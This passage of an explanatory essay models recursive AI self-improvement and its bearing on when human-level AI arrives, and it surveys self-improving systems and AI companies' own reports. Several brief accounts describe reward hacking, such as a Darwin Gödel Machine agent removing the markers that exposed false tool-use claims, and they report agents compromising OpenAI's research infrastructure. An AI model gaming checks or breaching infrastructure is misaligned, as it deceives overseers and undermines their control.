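Only the first two cases reach human level before 2100. With p at 1.5, the singularity would come in 2036, a year after human level, so a breakdown in growth at that point would not change the date of human level. With p at 1, there is no singularity. The lowest exponent that still reaches human level by 2100 is about 0.56, well inside the range of diminishing returns.

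The other assumptions matter as much as the exponent. With p at 0.5, raising k from 0.2 to 0.25 brings arrival forward from 2116 to 2098. Keeping k at 0.2 but setting human level at 50 instead of 100 brings it forward to 2087. The pace k could also rise over time, because companies hire more researchers and buy more chips. If k starts at 0.2 and grows by 3% a year, reaching a human level of 100 takes about 44 years instead of 90.

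Outside inputs have recently grown much faster than that. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product of the three, "effective compute", therefore grows roughly tenfold a year. The report also warns that ability may rise only linearly if each further gain requires exponentially more effective compute.

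A hard ceiling changes the result completely if it lies below human level. If ability cannot rise above 50, it never reaches 100, whatever the values of p and k. Ord lists several ceilings that might stop self-improvement, and some of them could lie this low, such as the best that neural networks can do, the lack of training data for some skills, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. A ceiling above human level does less harm. Ord models one by subtracting a term that grows as ability approaches the ceiling K:

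dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

With k at 0.2, ability takes 23 years to get from 1 to 100 if there is no ceiling, 26 years if the ceiling K is 200, and 35 years if K is 110. So a forecaster who is confident that self-improvement will level off still has to consider the level at which it will do so.

### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 for how research produces new technology, and Ord uses it to explain what determines p:

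dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only 62%, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology's growth rate falls as technology advances, and it falls faster when β is larger.

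If the number of human researchers stays constant, p is 1 − β, which is always below 1. AI changes this because better AI means more research labour. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be their computational efficiency, meaning how much work they do with a given amount of computing power. With C as the computing power available, labour is L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

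dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and therefore, with C held constant,

p = 1 + λ − β

Having AI do the research adds λ to the exponent. If λ is larger than β, the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress accelerates by itself.

But even when λ is smaller than β, the contribution of AI researchers can determine whether human level arrives this century. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.8, p is 0.2 with a constant number of human researchers and 0.6 with AI researchers. Progress is not explosive in either case, but in the illustrative example, with k kept at 0.2, human level arrives in about 2092 with AI researchers and about 2269 without them.

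Ord points out that this model describes an explosion in labour rather than intelligence, because A measures efficiency. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. But the model overestimates how well a system below human level could improve itself, because it assumes that AI can already do research as well as a person can. Greater efficiency only provides more copies of the same researcher, which can't make up for a skill they all lack.

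### Work that people still have to do

A system below human level will probably be able to do only part of the research. Suppose a project would take human researchers a year. AI does a share f of the work s times faster than they would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so the progress multiplier is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up of a program when only part of it can run faster. If AI does half the work ten times faster, the multiplier is 1.8. However fast the AI gets, the multiplier stays below 2, because people still need six months to do their half of a year's work.

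When s is very large, the multiplier is close to 1/(1 − f). It is 2 if AI does 50% of the work, 10 at 90%, 50 at 98% and 100 at 99%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed of research because it halves the work left for people. The share f is measured in working time, not number of tasks. A system that can do 99 out of 100 tasks still leaves people half the work if the last task takes up half the researchers' time.

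This holds back a system that is still below human level. Such a system lacks some cognitive skills, and if research requires any of them, f can't reach 100%. Extra copies and faster chips increase s but don't change f. Suppose f stays at 90%. When the AI works at human speed, making it 1% faster speeds up research by 0.9%. At nine times human speed, the same improvement speeds up research by only 0.5%, and at ninety times, by 0.09%. The feedback therefore weakens as the AI gets faster, which an equation with a constant exponent doesn't show.

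If people alone would need another 30 years to reach human-level AI, a multiplier limited to 10 could still reduce this to three. But the formula assumes that people do the work the AI can't do. In unaided self-improvement nobody does that work, so a single essential task beyond the AI's abilities stops the research.

The formula also assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. The multiplier would be higher if researchers found ways to replace scarce human judgement with many cheap AI-run experiments, and lower if people had to spend a lot of time checking the AI's work.

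### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Economists have started using data to estimate how strong the feedback is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI has reached a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems would make AI progress speed up even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They conclude that it probably has not, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

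In their basic model, people and AI systems improve algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI systems more capable. They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

(effect of existing algorithms on further improvements) + (effect of AI capabilities on improvements) × (effect of algorithms on capabilities) > 1

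The left-hand side is the total feedback exponent, so the inequality is equivalent to p > 1. The first term is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where ideas have become harder to find, so the loop through AI capabilities would have to make up the difference.

To quantify the condition, they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year, so a given proportional increase in research effort eventually yields an equal proportional increase in efficiency. They also estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must increase research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

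Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, short of the 15% required, which would have meant a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

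Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and plausible changes to the inputs would raise or lower the threshold substantially. They list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure alone changed, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. If they were growing at double the assumed rate, the threshold would rise to about 31%. The result is therefore weak evidence that p is below 1 today, and weaker evidence about p in ten years. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

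Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that the skills that feed back into AI research accelerate while others don't. They call the capabilities that help improve algorithms "narrow" and those that matter for the wider economy "broad". Only narrow capabilities appear in the condition for accelerating algorithmic progress. Acceleration spreads to broad capabilities only if better algorithms keep improving them, which a shortage of data on messier kinds of work could prevent. Human-level AI requires broad capabilities, so p could rise above 1 for algorithms while AI remained below human level at many other tasks. But Cunningham and colleagues note that narrow progress might also turn into broad progress, for example if a system pursuing better benchmark scores discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

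Something similar can happen within AI research itself. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts, and AI can improve only one of them. If their computing costs add up, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. However large A₂ becomes, A can never exceed A₁. AI would cause a "growth spurt" that ends when the other part accounts for nearly all the cost.

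### When software has to wait for compute

AI companies need computing power to train their final models, run experiments, and run the AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If ideas are useless until tested, a large increase in AI researchers would mostly lead to longer waits for the same machines. We don't know how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

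Training compute may limit software in a different way. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the better algorithms, in other words, pay off mainly when companies also use more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T

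where C is now capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, and T is training compute. If T is 4, raising A from 2 to 4 doubles capability from 8 to 16. Raising A from 4 to 1,000 adds nothing. Self-improvement in software would then stall as soon as compute stopped growing, no matter how good the AI was at research.

They reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because large and growing computers were available. An AI that had to improve itself with a fixed amount of compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

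Running more AI researchers may also bring rapidly diminishing returns. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns diminished much faster than the returns on human labour.

Limited compute is a stronger objection to a sudden explosion than to human-level AI by 2100, because companies can build many chips and power stations in 74 years. More capable AI also earns money that pays for more compute and data, which make AI still more capable. Cunningham and colleagues leave these economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect the loops to be slower than the software loop. Slow loops can still matter over several decades, unless political opposition or a shortage of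 power or capital stops the expansion.

### Feedback too weak to sustain itself

Even if p never rises above 1, feedback can bring human-level AI closer. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows this with a model built around a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI research ability would raise later research productivity if there were no obstacles. Some of that gain is lost because results fail evaluation or nobody builds them into the next system, and χ is the fraction that remains. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly research gets harder as AI advances. A small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effects die away if R is below 1.

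This threshold is closely related to the others. Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale. If χa and σ are constant and there is no delay between cycles, converting his equation to the ordinary scale gives the growth equation with p = 1 + χa − σ, the same form as Ord's 1 + λ − β. R is then above 1 exactly when p is above 1.

In his simulations, ability starts at 0 and can rise toward 1, the limit of the current approach to AI research. He places AGI, meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, a figure he picked to match surveys in which the median expert expects it around 2050.

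| Recursive gain a | Is R ever above 1? | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| 0.5 | No | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| 3 | Briefly | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| 6 | Yes, from the start | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| 15 | Yes, from the start | 4.50 | 4.95 |

When a is 0.5, the feedback never comes close to sustaining itself, but AGI still arrives more than two and a half years sooner. When a is 3, AGI arrives 11 years sooner, even though R rises only slightly above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI. R eventually falls below 1 in every case because research gets harder near the limit, but AI keeps the ability it has already gained.

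The dates are weak evidence of when AI will reach human level, because Burtsev chose the values of a and σ to produce different kinds of behaviour and says that no direct measurements of them exist. He also assumes that the limit is above AGI, so the simulations leave out the case where the current approach to AI can't reach AGI.

In Burtsev's basic model, more compute or staff makes research faster without changing R, because it speeds up the gains and the hardening equally. The speed of progress therefore does not prove whether the feedback is self-sustaining. In the model with bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues describe, by contrast, a shortage of compute can weaken the feedback itself, and spending AI revenue on compute can push it over the threshold. Burtsev also allows for some of this, since compute could raise a or χ, but he leaves it out of his simulations.

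He also finds that AI companies can have self-sustaining feedback as a group even when none of them has it alone. An improvement at one company may help a second, whose work helps a third, and some of the benefit returns to the first. Estimates from a single company's staff, such as Anthropic's, could miss this effect.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation describes continuous improvement, but AI systems improve in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It might be seconds for redesigning the software around a model, months for developing a better training method, and decades for building a successor to the most advanced chipmaking machines.

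Ord illustrates the effect of ever shorter rounds with a 1985 example by Ray Solomonoff. According to Genewein and colleagues, Solomonoff was the first to discuss hyperbolic growth from AI improving itself. In the example, AI systems take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and each doubling also doubles the speed at which they think. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, converges to four years, by which point computing speed would become infinite.

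Ord shows that this result depends on the rounds getting shorter without limit. If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, however large each gain is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but there is no singularity. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of a round can shrink towards zero, so he considers singularities harder to reach than recent economic models imply.

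The minimum doubling time matters much less for reaching human level. Going from 1 to 100 takes seven doublings, which take slightly under four years in Solomonoff's example. With a six-month minimum they take five and a half years, and if every doubling takes two years, they take 14. The minimum would delay human level past 2100 only if it were very long. If each doubling takes ten years, human level arrives in 2096, and if each takes twelve, it arrives in 2110. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about delay. If R is 1.5 and a cycle lasts six months, a small gain can grow by at most half in each cycle, however fast the research within it is.

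### What the exponent can and can't show

Ord raises the more basic problem that nobody has agreed on how to put numbers on AI ability. Chess players use Elo ratings, which are the logarithm of a more fundamental measure of strength. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale but exponentially on the underlying one, and both descriptions are valid.

The same is true of A in the growth equation. In the illustrative example with p = 1, ability took 23 years to go from 1 to 100. If we measure ability by the base-10 logarithm of A instead, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 over the same 23 years. The exponent is now 0, but the arrival date hasn't changed. A forecaster therefore can't interpret an exponent without knowing the distance to human level on the same scale. Taking p from one measure of progress and the distance from another could make a forecast wrong by centuries.

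Whether growth leads to a singularity doesn't depend on choices like this one, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite while AI remains below human level. METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, would be infinite for a system that never failed at the kinds of task tested. Ord notes that such a system might still be uncreative or slow to learn. Even unlimited efficiency might not help with skills that have no clear way to score the results.

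These problems lead to a disagreement about what to measure. Cunningham and colleagues say that tracking their condition and extrapolating when it might cross 1 is arguably the most important empirical exercise for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. Ord argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because an explosion depends on the feedback at every later level of ability. He accepts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it, but he would also track whether the exponent is changing and how short a generation can become. Cunningham and colleagues partly agree, since they say the acceleration they define could be temporary.

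The disagreement matters less for forecasts of human-level AI, which depend only on the rate of progress between today's level and human level. Even a temporary acceleration in that range has its full effect on the arrival date. The size of that effect also depends on how uncertain the date was to begin with.

Ord told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He still warns that AI could speed up research dangerously without changing the shape of the growth curve. If AI made research ten times faster and the feedback then stopped, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

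## What self-improving systems have done so far

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that improve themselves or other AI systems. The results give some idea of how strong the feedback is in practice. The important facts about each program are what it changed (its code, its successor, or its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training), who set the goal and scored the result, whether it got better at making improvements, and where its progress stopped.

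### Eurisko and AlphaZero

In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote AM, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to rediscover parts of elementary mathematics. AM slowed down once it reached concepts that its heuristics didn't suit. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could apply its heuristics to one another to produce new ones.

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget under a very long set of rules. Lenat won a national tournament in 1981 with a fleet Eurisko helped design, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. He reviewed the program's results as it ran and steered it away from unpromising ideas. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. Eurisko is therefore an early case of assisted self-improvement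 by a system far below human level.

Eurisko changed how it improved itself, which many later systems can't do. But it also rated its own heuristics, and one that had discovered nothing earned a high rating by listing itself as a discoverer of valuable ones.

Eurisko also eventually stopped making progress, and in 1984 Lenat turned to writing down common-sense knowledge by hand, which he thought such programs lacked. He and John Seely Brown attributed some of AM's early success to Lenat's choice of notation. AM wrote its concepts as short Lisp programs, in which a small change to a piece of mathematics often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics, while in most other fields a small change gives nonsense.

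AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, had a score that it couldn't corrupt. Its makers gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi and a neural network with random weights, so it began by playing random moves. To choose a move, it searched through possible continuations and used the network to judge the positions. The search found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. AlphaZero then trained the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win, and the better network made the next search better. In chess it overtook Stockfish, a program already much stronger than any human, after about four hours on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor for Go alone, used no human games and made in days the progress of a human lifetime, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

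AlphaZero improved unaided from far below human level to far above it, and each gain helped produce the next. But it had the exact rules, could play as many practice games as its chips allowed, and always received the correct result of each game. AI researchers have none of these advantages in full. Their experiments are expensive, and they often disagree about whether a new model is better. AlphaZero also didn't change the learning procedure that DeepMind wrote. Its gains levelled off in each game, and a network trained for chess couldn't play Go or do AI research.

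### Programs that rewrite programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for improvements to computer code. People give it a starting program and a way to score new versions. Language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes, the scorer tests each one, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power, and a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method uses.

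AlphaEvolve also made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The operation must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so speeding it up further could not have saved more than that. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, AI was helping to produce its own successor. But at 1% a round, ten rounds would save less than 10% of the training time, and a model that is faster to train isn't necessarily better at finding the next saving.

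A more ambitious line of work goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change would help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody could build a practical version until language models became good enough to act as agents. An agent here is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions.

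*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests changes to the code of coding agents instead of proving that the changes help. The system keeps an archive of these agents. In each round it selects some of them as parents, and each parent rewrites its own code to make a new agent, which then takes a coding test. Because the archive holds more than the current best agent, the search can return to a line of agents that looked weak at first.

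On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, the score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test of coding in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A version without self-improvement did worse. Because rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, this is some direct evidence that a gain in one round can carry over to the next.

However, the language model's weights never changed, people chose the tests, and the agents couldn't alter the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. In one side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed these claims, much as Eurisko's heuristic had cheated forty years earlier.

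Training new models also brought larger gains than rewriting the code around an old one. Successive models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post on how AI is speeding up the company's research.

*Hyperagents* (2026) presents probably the strongest published successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Getting better at coding also makes an agent better at rewriting itself, but getting better at grading mathematics doesn't. Hyperagents can therefore edit the procedure that generates their changes as well as the code that does the task. They improved at coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading olympiad mathematics, and outperformed the original Darwin Gödel Machine. They also got better at improving themselves, which the recursive argument depends on, but on tasks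 that people had chosen and could score.

Other successors address different weaknesses. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how well whole lines of descent perform, because an agent's own score may be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the evaluators along with the agents. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), earlier systems relied on a fixed test staying valid however good the agents became. Letting the evaluators evolve could keep the test hard enough, but it also gives the system some influence over its own score again.

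### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones. The measurements in this part are the companies' own, and outsiders can't check most of them.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the code to be made as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world gain in training speed. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows a very large improvement in eleven months at one part of AI research.

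Mythos Preview is much better than Opus 4 at improving training code, but this doesn't show that AI caused the improvement. Human researchers and larger computers also helped, and Anthropic has not published a comparison with a model that its staff developed without AI. One would expect a steep rise in this ability from strong feedback, but also from ordinary progress by people.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in around a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power and 800 cumulative hours, far more than two people work in a week. The agents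 designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 moments, picked because its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour while working with Claude. Each model saw the work up to that point and suggested the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the human did. The best model of November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement seems to be improving, but people with good judgement were still well ahead.

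Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain from working with Mythos Preview, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Code review has become a new bottleneck because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

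In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February, which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90%, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At the highest level, it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without people. Anthropic found no area where Claude does this, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The company built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, so its accuracy depends on how well those records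 describe the work.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a safety report that accompanies a model's release, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. This is compatible with the index. If the 26% is a share of working time, the tasks Claude leads take no human time, and everything else takes as long as before, the progress multiplier is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Help with the other tasks would raise it, while supervision and waiting for computing power would lower it.

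The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve, so it doesn't mean that the agents did the work of three extra researchers for every human one.

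Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures do.

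### A test with open questions

Most of these results come from tasks in which someone else supplied the goal and the score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something closer to a researcher's whole job. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was designed for. The agents had six days, $3,000 for the use of AI models and additional money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

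The authors rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers criticised the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing, but found a few minor results interesting.

The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, with no human help beyond logistics such as fixing a bug in the agent software. Nine of the eleven project collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The median predicted probability that the papers would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

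The failures came from poor judgement. Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its AI reviewer never accepted the paper in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agent responded by adding caveats rather than starting again. Both agents left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

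The AI reviewers listed many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but only among minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reliable AI reviewers could help train better AI researchers, because it may be easier to recognise good research than to produce it. But they can't tell whether these reviewers were reliable, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got both right.

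Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. In a repeat of one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model or one piece of software. Companies have released stronger models since. Still, the same generation of AI that beat skilled people at optimising training code couldn't produce an acceptable answer to an open research question in six days.

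This matters more if much of AI progress comes from open-ended research. Anthropic argues that ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues list several other examples, including agents that beat the human baseline in a contest to train a small language model quickly. But they say nobody knows how much of frontier AI development consists of such work. If most of it does, AI could bring human-level AI much closer even while its judgement remains poor. Otherwise, Lambert's worry about missing ideas matters more.

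### Longer tasks and faster developers

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Anthropic reports METR's figures as about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because that is near the longest horizon its tasks can measure.

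An AI with a long time horizon may still be unable to do a researcher's job for that long. METR uses tasks with outcomes it can score, and succeeding half the time may not be enough when one mistake ruins a week's experiment. Rising horizons show that AI can take on larger pieces of research, but they don't measure how much faster research goes, because people may still have to divide up the work, check it and deal with the half that fails.

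METR tested working speed more directly in a 2025 experiment. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19% longer, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A follow-up in early 2026 pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If those are the tasks where AI helps most, leaving them out of the study makes the speed-up look too small.

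The 2025 result involved much weaker models, so it is out of date as an estimate of what AI can do. It is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. Anthropic cites METR's research on this point when it discounts its staff's fourfold estimate.

### Better measurements

Forecasters would most like to know the progress multiplier, but no published figure measures it well. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measurements that would help. They think benchmarks can show that AI is getting closer to automating research but not how far it still has to go, partly because most benchmarks cover software engineering and not the choice of what to work on.

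One proposal is to compare AI systems alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks; if mixed teams do best, people still add something. Another is to track how much the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls each year, which measures progress rather than how active the agents are. Companies could also report how researchers use their time, how many researchers they employ, the share of research spending that goes to computing, and which actions AI systems may take without approval. Chan and colleagues recommend using these measures together because each can mislead. For instance, the share spent on computing also rises when a company buys more chips.

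Cunningham and colleagues, whose calibration suggested that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures could help separate AI's contribution from that of people and larger computers. The public now depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

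In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies agree on standard ways to monitor this. Companies may hesitate to do it alone because they fear competitors and regulators. Sarma and colleagues also suggest that forecasters with long timelines should revise their assumptions once AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. By Anthropic's index, the company's own research is well below that threshold if "substantially automated" means that Claude leads the work, and far above it if collaborating is enough.

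### Is assisted self-improvement already happening?

AI systems can improve AI before they reach human level. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training, and Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic uses to build later versions of Claude. Both systems are still below human level because they are much worse than people at choosing research goals and recognising dead ends.

There is good evidence that each gain helps with the next for AlphaZero, and modest evidence for coding agents that rewrite themselves. The evidence is suggestive at AI companies, where newer models are much better at AI research tasks and older models helped build them. But nobody outside the companies can say how much slower progress would have been without that help.

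None of these systems shows that gains will continue all the way to human level. AlphaZero improved that far, but only in games. Eurisko stalled, and the agents that rewrite their own code don't change the underlying language model. Current methods could get stuck on research judgement, or it could improve with a few more generations of models, as coding did.

Limits outside the research itself have already slowed it at least once. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down part of its training system. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it restricted Astra, its most capable model, and the computing power devoted to Astra-class training fell by 59% in the following week. Increased training of other models offset about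 85% of that decline. Restrictions on one model may therefore redirect research more than they reduce it, at least in the short run.

Assisted self-improvement from below human level is already happening. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described it as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", Scientific American reports. By August 2026, AI was doing most of the coding and many of the experiments for the next AI. No system has improved itself unaided to human level across virtually all domains, and no published system has come close. The progress multiplier is probably above 1 today, but there is no good public evidence that it has stayed above 2.

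## Which systems a forecast should count

AI systems already do part of the research behind their successors, so AI will probably help build the first human-level system. A forecast of "human-level AI by 2100" could then mean that a human-level system will exist by 2100, that people will have built one by then, or that a weaker system that later reaches human level will already be running by then. A forecaster can give each of these a different probability without contradiction.

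### Any route, built by people, or backdated

Under an any-route rule, a forecaster counts a system from the day it reaches human level, whether human researchers, other AI systems or its own rewriting brought it there. This rule suits most uses of forecasts. A machine that can do an accountant's job competes with accountants regardless of who designed it. Muehlhauser adds that long-term forecasts of what technology can do are probably easier than forecasts of how it will do it, because the economic incentives are stronger for capabilities than for particular methods. For example, it is easier to predict how much computation a dollar will buy in 20 years than which chip design will supply it. Similarly, a forecaster may have a fair idea of when machines will match humans without knowing which route will get them there.

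Under a built-by-people rule, a forecaster counts only systems that human researchers brought all the way to human level. The resulting forecast measures how hard AI is for human researchers to build. It can also be used to estimate how many years AI help will save, since that requires a date for human-level AI without such help. But it is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do in 2100.

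Under a backdating rule, a system that eventually reaches human level counts from the day its makers first switched it on, however weak it was then. This rule helps identify the last chance to intervene. If people can't reliably stop a system once it has begun to improve itself, that chance is the decision to start it, which might come years before the system reaches human level.

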